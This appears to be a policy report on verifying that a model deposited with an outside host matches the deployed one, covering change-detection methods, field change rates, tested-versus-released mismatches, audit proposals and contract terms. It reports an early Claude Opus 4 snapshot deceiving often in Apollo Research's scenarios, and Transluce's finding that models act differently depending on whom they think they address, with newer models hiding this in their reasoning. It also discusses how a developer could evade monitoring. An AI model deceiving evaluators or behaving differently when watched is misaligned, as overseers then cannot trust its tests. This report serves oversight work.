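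| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The tracker could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the removal of about one weight in 1,000.

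All three methods had trouble with LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a model through a small add-on. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could patch a production model this way, so a host can't assume the tracker would detect every patch.

### What hourly tracking found

The team then tracked 189 endpoints at ten companies, sending requests every hour for more than four months in 2025. Tracking started and stopped at different times, so the average endpoint was observed for about 83 days. Over a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, the team detected 37 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

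| Company | Endpoints | Changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only 33 of the 189 endpoints belonged to developers of closed frontier models (OpenAI and xAI), and none belonged to Anthropic or Google. Those 33 had one change in 9.7 endpoint-years, compared with 36 changes in 33.1 endpoint-years at the other companies. Most of the changes were at companies that serve other developers' open models. This is mildly encouraging for deposits of closed models, but the sample is small. OpenAI's endpoints had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but there would be a 5% chance of that even if their true rate were 0.43 changes per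 endpoint per year.

The count leaves out small changes. To avoid false alarms, the team reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The laboratory results show what the method can detect under good conditions, but the field record is closer to a count of large changes.

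The record also does not show what changed. In one case at Chutes, the visible tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model. When the researchers asked four of the companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

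### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a method that detects model changes from output text alone, using few tokens. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

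If two tokens lead the rest and their raw scores differ by δ, the chance of drawing the higher one at temperature *T* is

1/(1 + e^(−δ/*T*)).

When two tokens are exactly tied for the highest score, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose a tiny change in the weights raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance rises only to 50.25%, and it would take a huge number of replies to notice the difference. At a temperature of 0.001, its chance rises to more than 99.99%, so a few replies are enough. If one token was already well ahead, the same change would have no visible effect at the low temperature.

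Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and variation between servers create many of them. To find them, the method sends random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose replies differ. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of replies, and later sends each one three times per check.

Border-input tracking detected altered versions of nine small models with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached an AUC of 0.88 at $67 a year. When the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning, border-input tracking had an AUC of 0.87.

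The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models at 34 companies, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list, checking each once a day for 23 days, and found lasting changes on eight, which works out to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The rate is uncertain because the period was short and because a change counted only if the replies had been stable for four days before it and stayed different for four days after.

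One of the eight has a clear explanation. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on January 29, 2026 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many weights, even though the requested name appears to specify a fixed version.

A host could find border inputs more easily than an outsider can, because it can read the raw scores directly from its copy of the model. Endpoints that serve the same model tend to share border inputs, but the overlap is far from complete, so the host would still have to check each input on the live service.

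The bigger obstacle is that developers are withdrawing the settings both methods require. OpenAI offers neither log probabilities nor a choice of temperature with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and earlier versions already rejected unusual temperatures for its newer models. Hidden reasoning is also a problem because it conceals the first token, which both methods require. A developer that deposits a model could restore these settings for the host's test accounts. Otherwise, the host has to use more expensive tests of ordinary replies.

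A developer could also recognize a steady stream of requests containing only "x" and answer them with an old version of the model. Cheap monitoring of this kind is therefore better at catching careless changes than deliberate deception.

### Faults and prompt edits

In 2025, one of several faults at Anthropic kept the company's serving system from choosing the most likely tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recount that Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and made obvious syntax errors in code. Chauvin and colleagues report that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unidentified for weeks. On September 12, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had found the causes and put mitigations in place.

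A deposited copy running on software without the fault would have produced none of these errors. Researchers studying it would have described the model correctly but missed the faulty output that many users received. Replaying production records on the copy would probably have exposed the fault, because the copy would have assigned very low probabilities to the recorded tokens.

The same open model can behave quite differently depending on which company serves it. When Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared outside vendors' versions of the model with a reference, some reached only 61 to 72% similarity on rough measures of how the model calls tools.

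System prompts can change even faster than serving code. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X got a model with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three overlapping changes:

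| Dates in 2026 | Change | Models |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 10 | A fault kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 to April 20 | A new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of replies | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

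InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights and the API were unaffected by the problems behind the complaints. Tests of the API therefore can't replace tests of each product built on it. A host with an exact copy of the weights could have tested it against the API every hour and found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting noticeably worse results.

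The case also shows that even a developer that promises to tell the host about every deliberate change can't promptly report a fault it hasn't found. Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and its engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deleted reasoning. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing before a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

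### How fast a copy ages

If changes happen at a constant average rate of λ per year, and each is independent of the others, the chance that an endpoint is still unchanged after *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*).

If a model changes once a year on average, the chance that a deposited copy is still current after 90 days is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. The table uses rates from the tracking record, plus a rate of one change a year for comparison.

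| Changes per year | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (upper estimate for OpenAI) | 97% | 90% | 81% | 65% |
| 0.86 (all companies) | 93% | 81% | 65% | 42% |
| 1 | 92% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 2.2 (Fireworks) | 83% | 58% | 34% | 11% |

The formula fits the tracking data fairly well. At 0.86 changes a year and an average of 83 days of observation, about 34 of the 189 endpoints should have changed at least once, and 29 did.

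A constant, independent rate is still a doubtful assumption for any single model. OpenAI's two image repairs came within eight days of release, so the risk may be highest when a model is new. A change to a company's serving software can also affect many endpoints at once. If a host holds five models from one developer, all five may stop matching the deployed versions on the same day, but the formula assumes their risks are independent.

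The percentages apply only to unannounced changes behind a name that stays in service. They are too high if small patches count as changes, because the field record includes only large jumps. For a host that wants a copy of the newest model, announced releases make the copy out of date much sooner. At one unannounced change a year, a copy has a 78% chance of still matching its endpoint after 90 days, but only 22% of the replaced Claude and GPT models were still the newest after 90 days.

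### When an old copy is still useful

An old copy can exactly match a version that is still in service, and research on the copy then applies directly to the people and companies that use that version. Some of them will have built products around it and will keep using it until the shutdown date.

Findings about general mechanisms may remain true after the deposited copy stops matching the deployed model. If researchers find that a certain pattern of activations appears when a model gives an answer it internally represents as false, they can repeat the experiment on each new deposit. If the pattern has survived four updates, it is reasonable to assume provisionally that the current model has it too. If it disappeared after the first update, the finding describes only one version. A host that keeps its old copies can measure how long different kinds of findings last instead of guessing from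 how much the weights changed.

Retired models are also valuable for historical research and replication. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights long-term and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. A deposit would let outsiders study them in the meantime.

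An old copy is a poor guide to current safeguards because developers can change filters and prompts within days. After Anthropic tightened Claude Fable 5's filters in July 2026, the model scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark than it had in June, according to AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*. A host with the June filters would have overestimated what users could get from the July product.

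An old copy can also mislead researchers about current risks. A newer model may have abilities that the deposited one lacks, so a reassuring result on the old copy is weak evidence that the newer model is safe. Warning signs can also change. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, had found that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that in newer models this is "no longer visible". A researcher with only an old copy might wrongly conclude that reading the model's reasoning is enough to catch this behavior.

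### When to refresh a deposit

Fixed deposit dates are the easiest rule to plan for and enforce, but they work badly when releases are irregular. Suppose Anthropic had deposited its newest Opus model on the first day of each quarter in 2026. The deposits in January, April and July would have been Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8, and the host would have missed Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Over the first nine months of the year, the host's latest copy would have been the newest Opus on only 73 of 273 days, or 27%.

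Monthly deposits would have raised that figure to 78% and captured every version, but four of the nine deposits would have contained a model the host already had.

A deposit at every release avoids both problems. Anthropic would have made 12 deposits across its Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable lines between January 1 and November 9, 2026. Outsiders can easily check that a developer follows this rule, because releases are public. But a developer can change a model without calling it a release, and may switch a moving name such as chat-latest to a new version that has no public name of its own. The rule should therefore cover any new set of weights used to answer the public's requests, whatever the developer calls it.

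Under a threshold rule, the developer makes a new deposit whenever the production model has changed by more than an agreed amount. This spares the host from trivial updates, but someone has to choose a suitable measure of change and apply it. The parties should measure change from the last deposited copy, not from the previous production version. Otherwise, five patches could each raise the refusal rate by 1 percentage point without triggering a new deposit under a 2-point threshold, even though the rate had risen by 5 points in total.

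Chauvin and colleagues suggest that an alarm from log probability tracking, a cheap way to monitor a model for changes, should lead to a more thorough investigation. The host could respond by comparing the deposited and deployed models on the behaviors its researchers study, such as refusals, and requesting a new deposit if the difference exceeds the agreed limit. Some patches will not trigger the alarm, so the developer should still have to report changes to the weights.

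Storage costs are unlikely to determine the choice between these rules. If storage costs $25 per terabyte per month, keeping 12 models of 1 terabyte each costs $3,600 a year, or $10,800 for three separate copies of each. Secure delivery, checking and enough GPUs to run several large models would cost far more. The host can keep older versions in storage and load them only when a study needs them.

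A developer could instead deposit only the differences between versions, which works well for small add-ons. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has about 67 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA add-on stores a change to that matrix in about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Ordinary fine-tuning may change almost every weight, so the list of differences can be as long as the model, although small differences may compress well. For a newly trained model, the developer has to deposit the full set of weights.

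If a developer deposits only the differences between versions, the host needs the original and all nine updates, in order, to rebuild the tenth version. One damaged update makes every later version unusable. The developer should publish a hash of each complete version so that the host can check its reconstruction, and should send a full copy from time to time. The smaller files may also be easier for a thief to take unnoticed, but they are of little use without the original weights.

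It seems most practical for the developer to deposit a full copy of each new model and only the differences for later patches, and for the host to keep old versions for comparison. System prompts, filter rules and routing settings are tiny by comparison, so the developer could send a dated copy whenever they change. Filters that are themselves AI models are larger, but usually much smaller than the model they guard. The host should test the live service more often in the first few weeks after a release, when developers are still finding and fixing faults.

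## Cases where the tested and released models differed, and rules for preventing it

Deposits of closed production models are still only a proposal, so there are no recorded mismatches between deposited and deployed models. The nearest evidence comes from cases where outsiders tested or ranked one version of a model and the public got another.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by the votes of users, who send a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced a new family of models on April 5, advertised a score of 1417 on this leaderboard for Llama 4 Maverick. "An experimental chat version" earned that score, but Meta released the weights of a different version for download that day.

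The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the released model soon noticed that it lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder reported that the replies in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena wrote in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters, and announced a change to its rules. When LMArena scored the released version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

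Meta had partly disclosed the difference between the models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the name Meta submitted ended in "Experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models. LMArena could have prevented the confusion without any technical test by showing a score only next to the exact name of a publicly available model.

### Choosing the best of many versions

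LMArena had also let a few developers test several models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this out partly by collecting about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and recording how the models identified themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the leaderboard for models that handle images. They also found no guarantee that a ranked version was the one behind the developer's public API. (Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.)

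Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points above the true level on average. Singh and colleagues showed this effect in simulations and with variants they submitted themselves.

A developer with 27 checkpoints could likewise deposit the one that did best on safety tests without altering it, and the hash and signature would be valid. Brundage and colleagues call a similar mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and treats it as typical. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score and cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, for example at three. The equivalent rule for deposits is that a developer must deposit whatever version is answering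 users.

### Early snapshots given to outside testers

Differences between the tested and released versions of a model are normal when testing happens before release. Hurel and colleagues note that outsiders typically run such tests on development checkpoints, and that the developer often keeps training the model afterwards.

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had examined an early snapshot of the model. The snapshot deceived so often in Apollo's scenarios that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic reported that it had since largely fixed the snapshot's most serious problem, which was that it followed harmful instructions in the system prompt too readily. Apollo's result therefore probably made the released model look worse than it was, but readers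 had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests to judge by how much.

OpenAI's o3 model changed in the other direction. In December 2024, a preview version scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at the lower of two computing budgets. The version released in April 2025 scored about 53% at its medium setting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found the drop by retesting the model, and OpenAI confirmed that the two versions were different models.

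The clearest case from 2026 is Claude Mythos 5, whose biological and chemical weapons tests mostly used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic also disclosed.

| Case | Who revealed the difference | What comparing hashes would have shown | What a behavioral test would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Users of the released weights | A mismatch, if Meta had given LMArena the hash of the ranked version | A mismatch within a few prompts |
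| Meta's private variants | Singh and colleagues | That the files differed, but not which one Meta would release | Large differences easily, small ones only with many replies |
| Claude Opus 4 snapshot | Anthropic | A mismatch that the developer had already disclosed | Whether the released model still deceived in Apollo's scenarios |
| OpenAI o3 | ARC Prize Foundation | A mismatch | Lower scores, but not how much was due to the smaller computing budget |
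| Claude Mythos 5 snapshot | Anthropic | A mismatch, as with any helpful-only model | Whether the two versions had similar abilities |

Nobody needed cryptography to establish that these versions differed. In most cases the developer knew about the difference and had at least hinted at it, but outsiders had no measurement of how much it mattered. These cases suggest that behavioral tests are more useful than hashes, but they include only differences that were discovered, and a developer trying to conceal a substitution would avoid one that users could notice from the emojis in the model's output.

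Short deadlines make it harder to test the final version. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). More time allows deeper testing but also gives the developer longer to change the model before release. Testers could run the slower tests on an early checkpoint and then repeat a short set of tests on the final one.

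### Precedents from other industries

In software escrow, a supplier deposits a program's source code with an outside agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Escrow agents sell several levels of verification. In the simplest, the agent lists the files and checks that they are readable. In a more thorough check, the agent compiles the code and may compare the resulting program with the one the customer is running. The most thorough checks include installing and testing the compiled program. The working rule is that a deposit proves little until someone has built the product from it and compared the result with the version in use.

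A host can follow part of this rule by loading the deposited model and comparing its replies with those of the live service. Software escrow is easier to check because the customer has an installed copy to compare with the deposit, and the escrow agent can compile most programs within hours. Users of a closed model have only its replies, and repeating the training of a large model is expensive.

For both slot machines and voting machines, someone other than the manufacturer can check the software on equipment already in use. A laboratory examines a slot machine's software, and the regulator's approval includes a hash of it. An inspector can later visit a casino, pick a machine and check that its software has the approved hash. In the US program for certifying voting machines, the test laboratory also compiles the approved software itself and records the hashes, so that election officials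 can check their machines against them.

A production model is harder to inspect than a slot machine, which an inspector can open and whose software seldom changes. The model may run on thousands of processors in several data centers, and the developer could replace it the day after an inspection. Inspectors also need supervision. Ronald Harris, who checked gaming software for Nevada's gambling regulator, was convicted in the 1990s of rigging machines. A host should therefore have two people from different institutions confirm each match.

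Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed a hash check because they ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. The software detected official laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted in September 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the European Union later added road tests to its laboratory tests.

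A host should therefore test the service as customers use it, through accounts the developer can't identify. Cheating would be easier for an AI developer than it was for Volkswagen. Volkswagen had to rely on software to infer from signals such as steering wheel movement whether a car was being tested, and the company wasn't present when owners drove their cars. An AI developer receives every prompt, knows which account sent it, and can improve its method of recognizing testers at any time.

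### What the audit proposals require

Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. The levels differ in how auditors would establish that the model they examined is the one in use:

| Level | Evidence about the deployed model | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 per audit | Possible already |
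| AAL-2 | Statistical signatures and some continuous monitoring | $1 million or more per audit | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Automated detection of changes, and logs with cryptographic records of origin | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Statistical signatures, which are fingerprints computed from a model's outputs, first appear at AAL-2, the level the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A signature at this level can reveal a forgotten update or a wrong upload, but a host that wants to rule out deliberate substitution needs the methods of AAL-4. The upper levels cover everything a company does, including secret training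 runs. AAL-4 methods should be easier to apply to a single question, such as whether one service runs one file, than to a whole company.

The proposal also includes "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model, and would lapse or be downgraded if any of them changed materially. Similarly, aviation rules require an organization that no longer meets the terms of its approval to apply to amend it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the AI industry has not agreed on what counts as a material change.

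Charnock and colleagues address a different gap. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. They propose three levels:

- AL1 allows evaluators to send prompts and read replies, with minimal information about the model.
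- AL2 adds limited access to internals, such as log probabilities or some activations, and substantial information.
- AL3 gives full access to internals, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information.

These levels describe how much of a model evaluators can see, not whether it is the model the public uses. An evaluator with full AL3 access to last month's checkpoint could still be wrong about today's product. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, but the developer usually decides which updates are minor. An outside party could check that label with little effort by comparing the service's replies before and after the update.

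Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of the model, leaked passwords and access that lasts longer than it should. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google. They sort the remedies into technical, procedural and contractual measures and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. One of their principles is that access should be limited in time, which seems to conflict with a deposit meant to last for years. The host can do both by keeping the weights and closing each researcher's account when the project ends.

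### What current and proposed rules require

The EU Code comes closest to requiring developers to identify versions. Developers use its documentation form to record a unique name for the model, a list of its public versions and, where available, evidence of authenticity. The form's examples of such evidence are a hash if the developer distributes files and a web address if it offers a service. A web address is weak evidence, because it can stay the same when the developer replaces the weights behind it.

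Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model that could pose systemic risks, and update it if a change materially undermines the case for releasing the model. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Act itself allows the European Commission to evaluate a model that could pose systemic risks and to request access to it through an API or other means, including source code. The Commission could use that power to compare a deposited copy with the live service, but no rule requires it to.

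California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report doesn't have to include a hash of the model's weights. Large developers also have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, is broadly similar.

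The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan dated June 2, would require a similar report under federal law. The report would cover the release date, supported languages, intended use and risk assessments, but the draft lists no version identifier or hash. The draft also defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples do not include retraining. Because the draft defines a model as a particular set of weights, any retrained version is arguably a new model that needs a report, but a developer could argue just as plausibly that a patch is neither a new model nor a substantial modification. The Secretary of Commerce could settle the question by regulation.

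The draft's audit rules are stronger. Large developers would hire a licensed outside auditor twice a year and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. If a material change to a model invalidated an earlier finding of adequate safety, the auditor would have seven days to tell the government. The government could also order an extra audit after a substantial modification. These rules could support a check that deposited weights match the deployed model, but the auditor would assess catastrophic risk, and a change that invalidated research on a model's internals might not affect that risk.

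The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and NVIDIA signed it with Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. As described there, none of these layers requires developers to name versions, report updates or repeat tests. A developer could still make the matching of tested and deployed models one of the controls that its outside auditor examines.

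Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether the steps could become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump was also considering a 10-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the outside assessments or what makes an assessor independent. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, but the criticism seems fair, since two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

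The US government also has a framework for evaluating models, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish it. Outsiders can't tell whether it requires the released model to be the one the government tested.

| Rule | Status | Identifying versions | Reporting changes | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers choose whether to sign | Names, with a hash or web address where available | Updated report after important changes and usually every six months | When the safety case needs revising |
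| California's SB 53 | In force | No hash required | New report for a substantially modified model | Largely left to the developer's framework |
| House draft | Discussion draft | No identifier or hash listed | The same, plus auditors' seven-day reports | Audits twice a year, and possibly after a substantial modification |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None described | None described | Outside assessment, with no interval described |

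### Terms of a deposit agreement

As these rules don't require developers to prove that a particular file is in use, the duty would have to come from a contract between the developer and the host. Its central document would be a register of deployed versions, in which the developer records every set of weights that answers the public's requests. Here is part of an imaginary register for one product:

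| From | To | Weights | Prompt, filters and code | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | March 19 | 7f3c… | 12ab… | 100% |
| March 19 | April 2 | 7f3c… | 98de… | 100% |
| April 2 | Still in use | c41e… | 98de… | 90% |
| April 2 | Still in use | 7f3c… | 98de… | 10% |

The letters and digits are the beginnings of hashes. If the host holds the weights whose hash starts with 7f3c, its copy matched all of the product's traffic through April 1, although the developer changed the prompt, filters or code on March 19. Since April 2 it has matched only a tenth of the traffic, and the host needs a copy of the new weights. The register should cover products and APIs, full releases and trials on small groups of users, and retired versions. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of retired models included only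 47, which shows how incomplete such records can become when nobody is required to keep them.

*Notice of changes.* When a developer plans a change to the weights, it should send the host the new file before any user has access to the changed model. For an urgent repair, it is more realistic to notify the host within 24 hours afterwards. Developers could also be required to report faults within 24 hours of discovering them. The duty to notify should cover every change to the weights, however small.

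*Inspection rights.* The host should be able to choose production machines at random, request attestation reports from them, read the code that loads the weights and test the service through accounts the developer doesn't know about. The contract can limit the number of visits and require inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential. The contract also needs a quick way to settle disputes, or a developer could delay an inspection until it had changed the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A host could likewise record an unjustified refusal as a failed check.

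Staff interviews can reveal a system that nobody connected to the logs. An interviewer might ask an engineer which models answered users last Tuesday, who can change the routing without approval, and whether any customer gets a special version. The host would compare the answers with the register. Brundage and colleagues include interviews at AAL-2 and above, across several departments, to learn how a company makes decisions in practice. Interviews work best if employees can speak without a manager present and are protected from retaliation. The House draft would provide that protection for whistleblowers.

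*Penalties.* A fine deters cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. If a false entry in the register saves a developer $10 million and the host has a 50% chance of detecting it, the fine has to exceed $20 million. The House draft would allow up to $1 million for each violation of its main audit duties and count each day separately, so refusing an auditor access for 90 days could cost $90 million. A deposit agreement should not fine a developer for an honest mistake that it reports promptly, because that would give engineers a reason not to report mistakes.

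The host should have the right to announce, without the developer's consent, the dates between which its copy matched the service and when it stopped matching. Losing that public confirmation may worry a developer more than a fine. The contract should also run for a fixed term and bar the developer from withdrawing copies after an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's payment not depend on its findings, but warn that the auditor may still soften them to keep the client. A host that depends on one developer for money or models faces the same pressure.

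### Developers' objections

The first objection is cost. AAL-1 audits for each of the 12 deposits that a release-by-release rule would have required of Anthropic between January 1 and November 9, 2026 would have cost the company between $3.6 million and $7.2 million in total. Staff time may be a tighter limit than money. Charnock and colleagues note that the people who know how to set up secure access often have no time to do it, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate with evaluators and using standard terms instead of negotiating each contract. The host can also reserve full audits for major releases. Checking that a new version matches its deposited copy takes a hash, an attestation report and some API queries.

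Developers also worry about secrecy. A register would reveal more than published hashes do, including how a company routes its requests. Staff at a host that serves several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, separated duties and controlled reading rooms. These measures reduce leaks but don't eliminate them, so the full register should stay private. Theft of the weights is harder to address because no contractual penalty can recover a stolen model. A developer is entitled to refuse to deposit its weights until the host's security is good enough.

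The objection about speed is strongest for urgent repairs. A developer that discovers its safeguards can be bypassed may need to change the model or its filters within hours, and a rule that made it wait for the host's approval could leave users exposed. The agreement can avoid this by requiring the developer to notify the host but not to get its permission. The developer could then release the repair at once, and the host would mark its copy as out of date until it had received and checked the new version. Longer evaluations before a major release are a burden, as Charnock and colleagues accept, because they can interfere with the schedule. But checking that the weights match doesn't have to delay a release, since the host can finish the check while the new model is in use.

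Brundage and colleagues add that monitoring for changes helps developers, who want to know when an update has accidentally made a model worse. Anthropic took weeks to trace the faults behind users' complaints in 2025 and again in 2026, and a dated register of every change would have given its engineers a list of possible causes. Developers probably already keep most of this information for their own use, so the main new burden would be letting an outsider check it.
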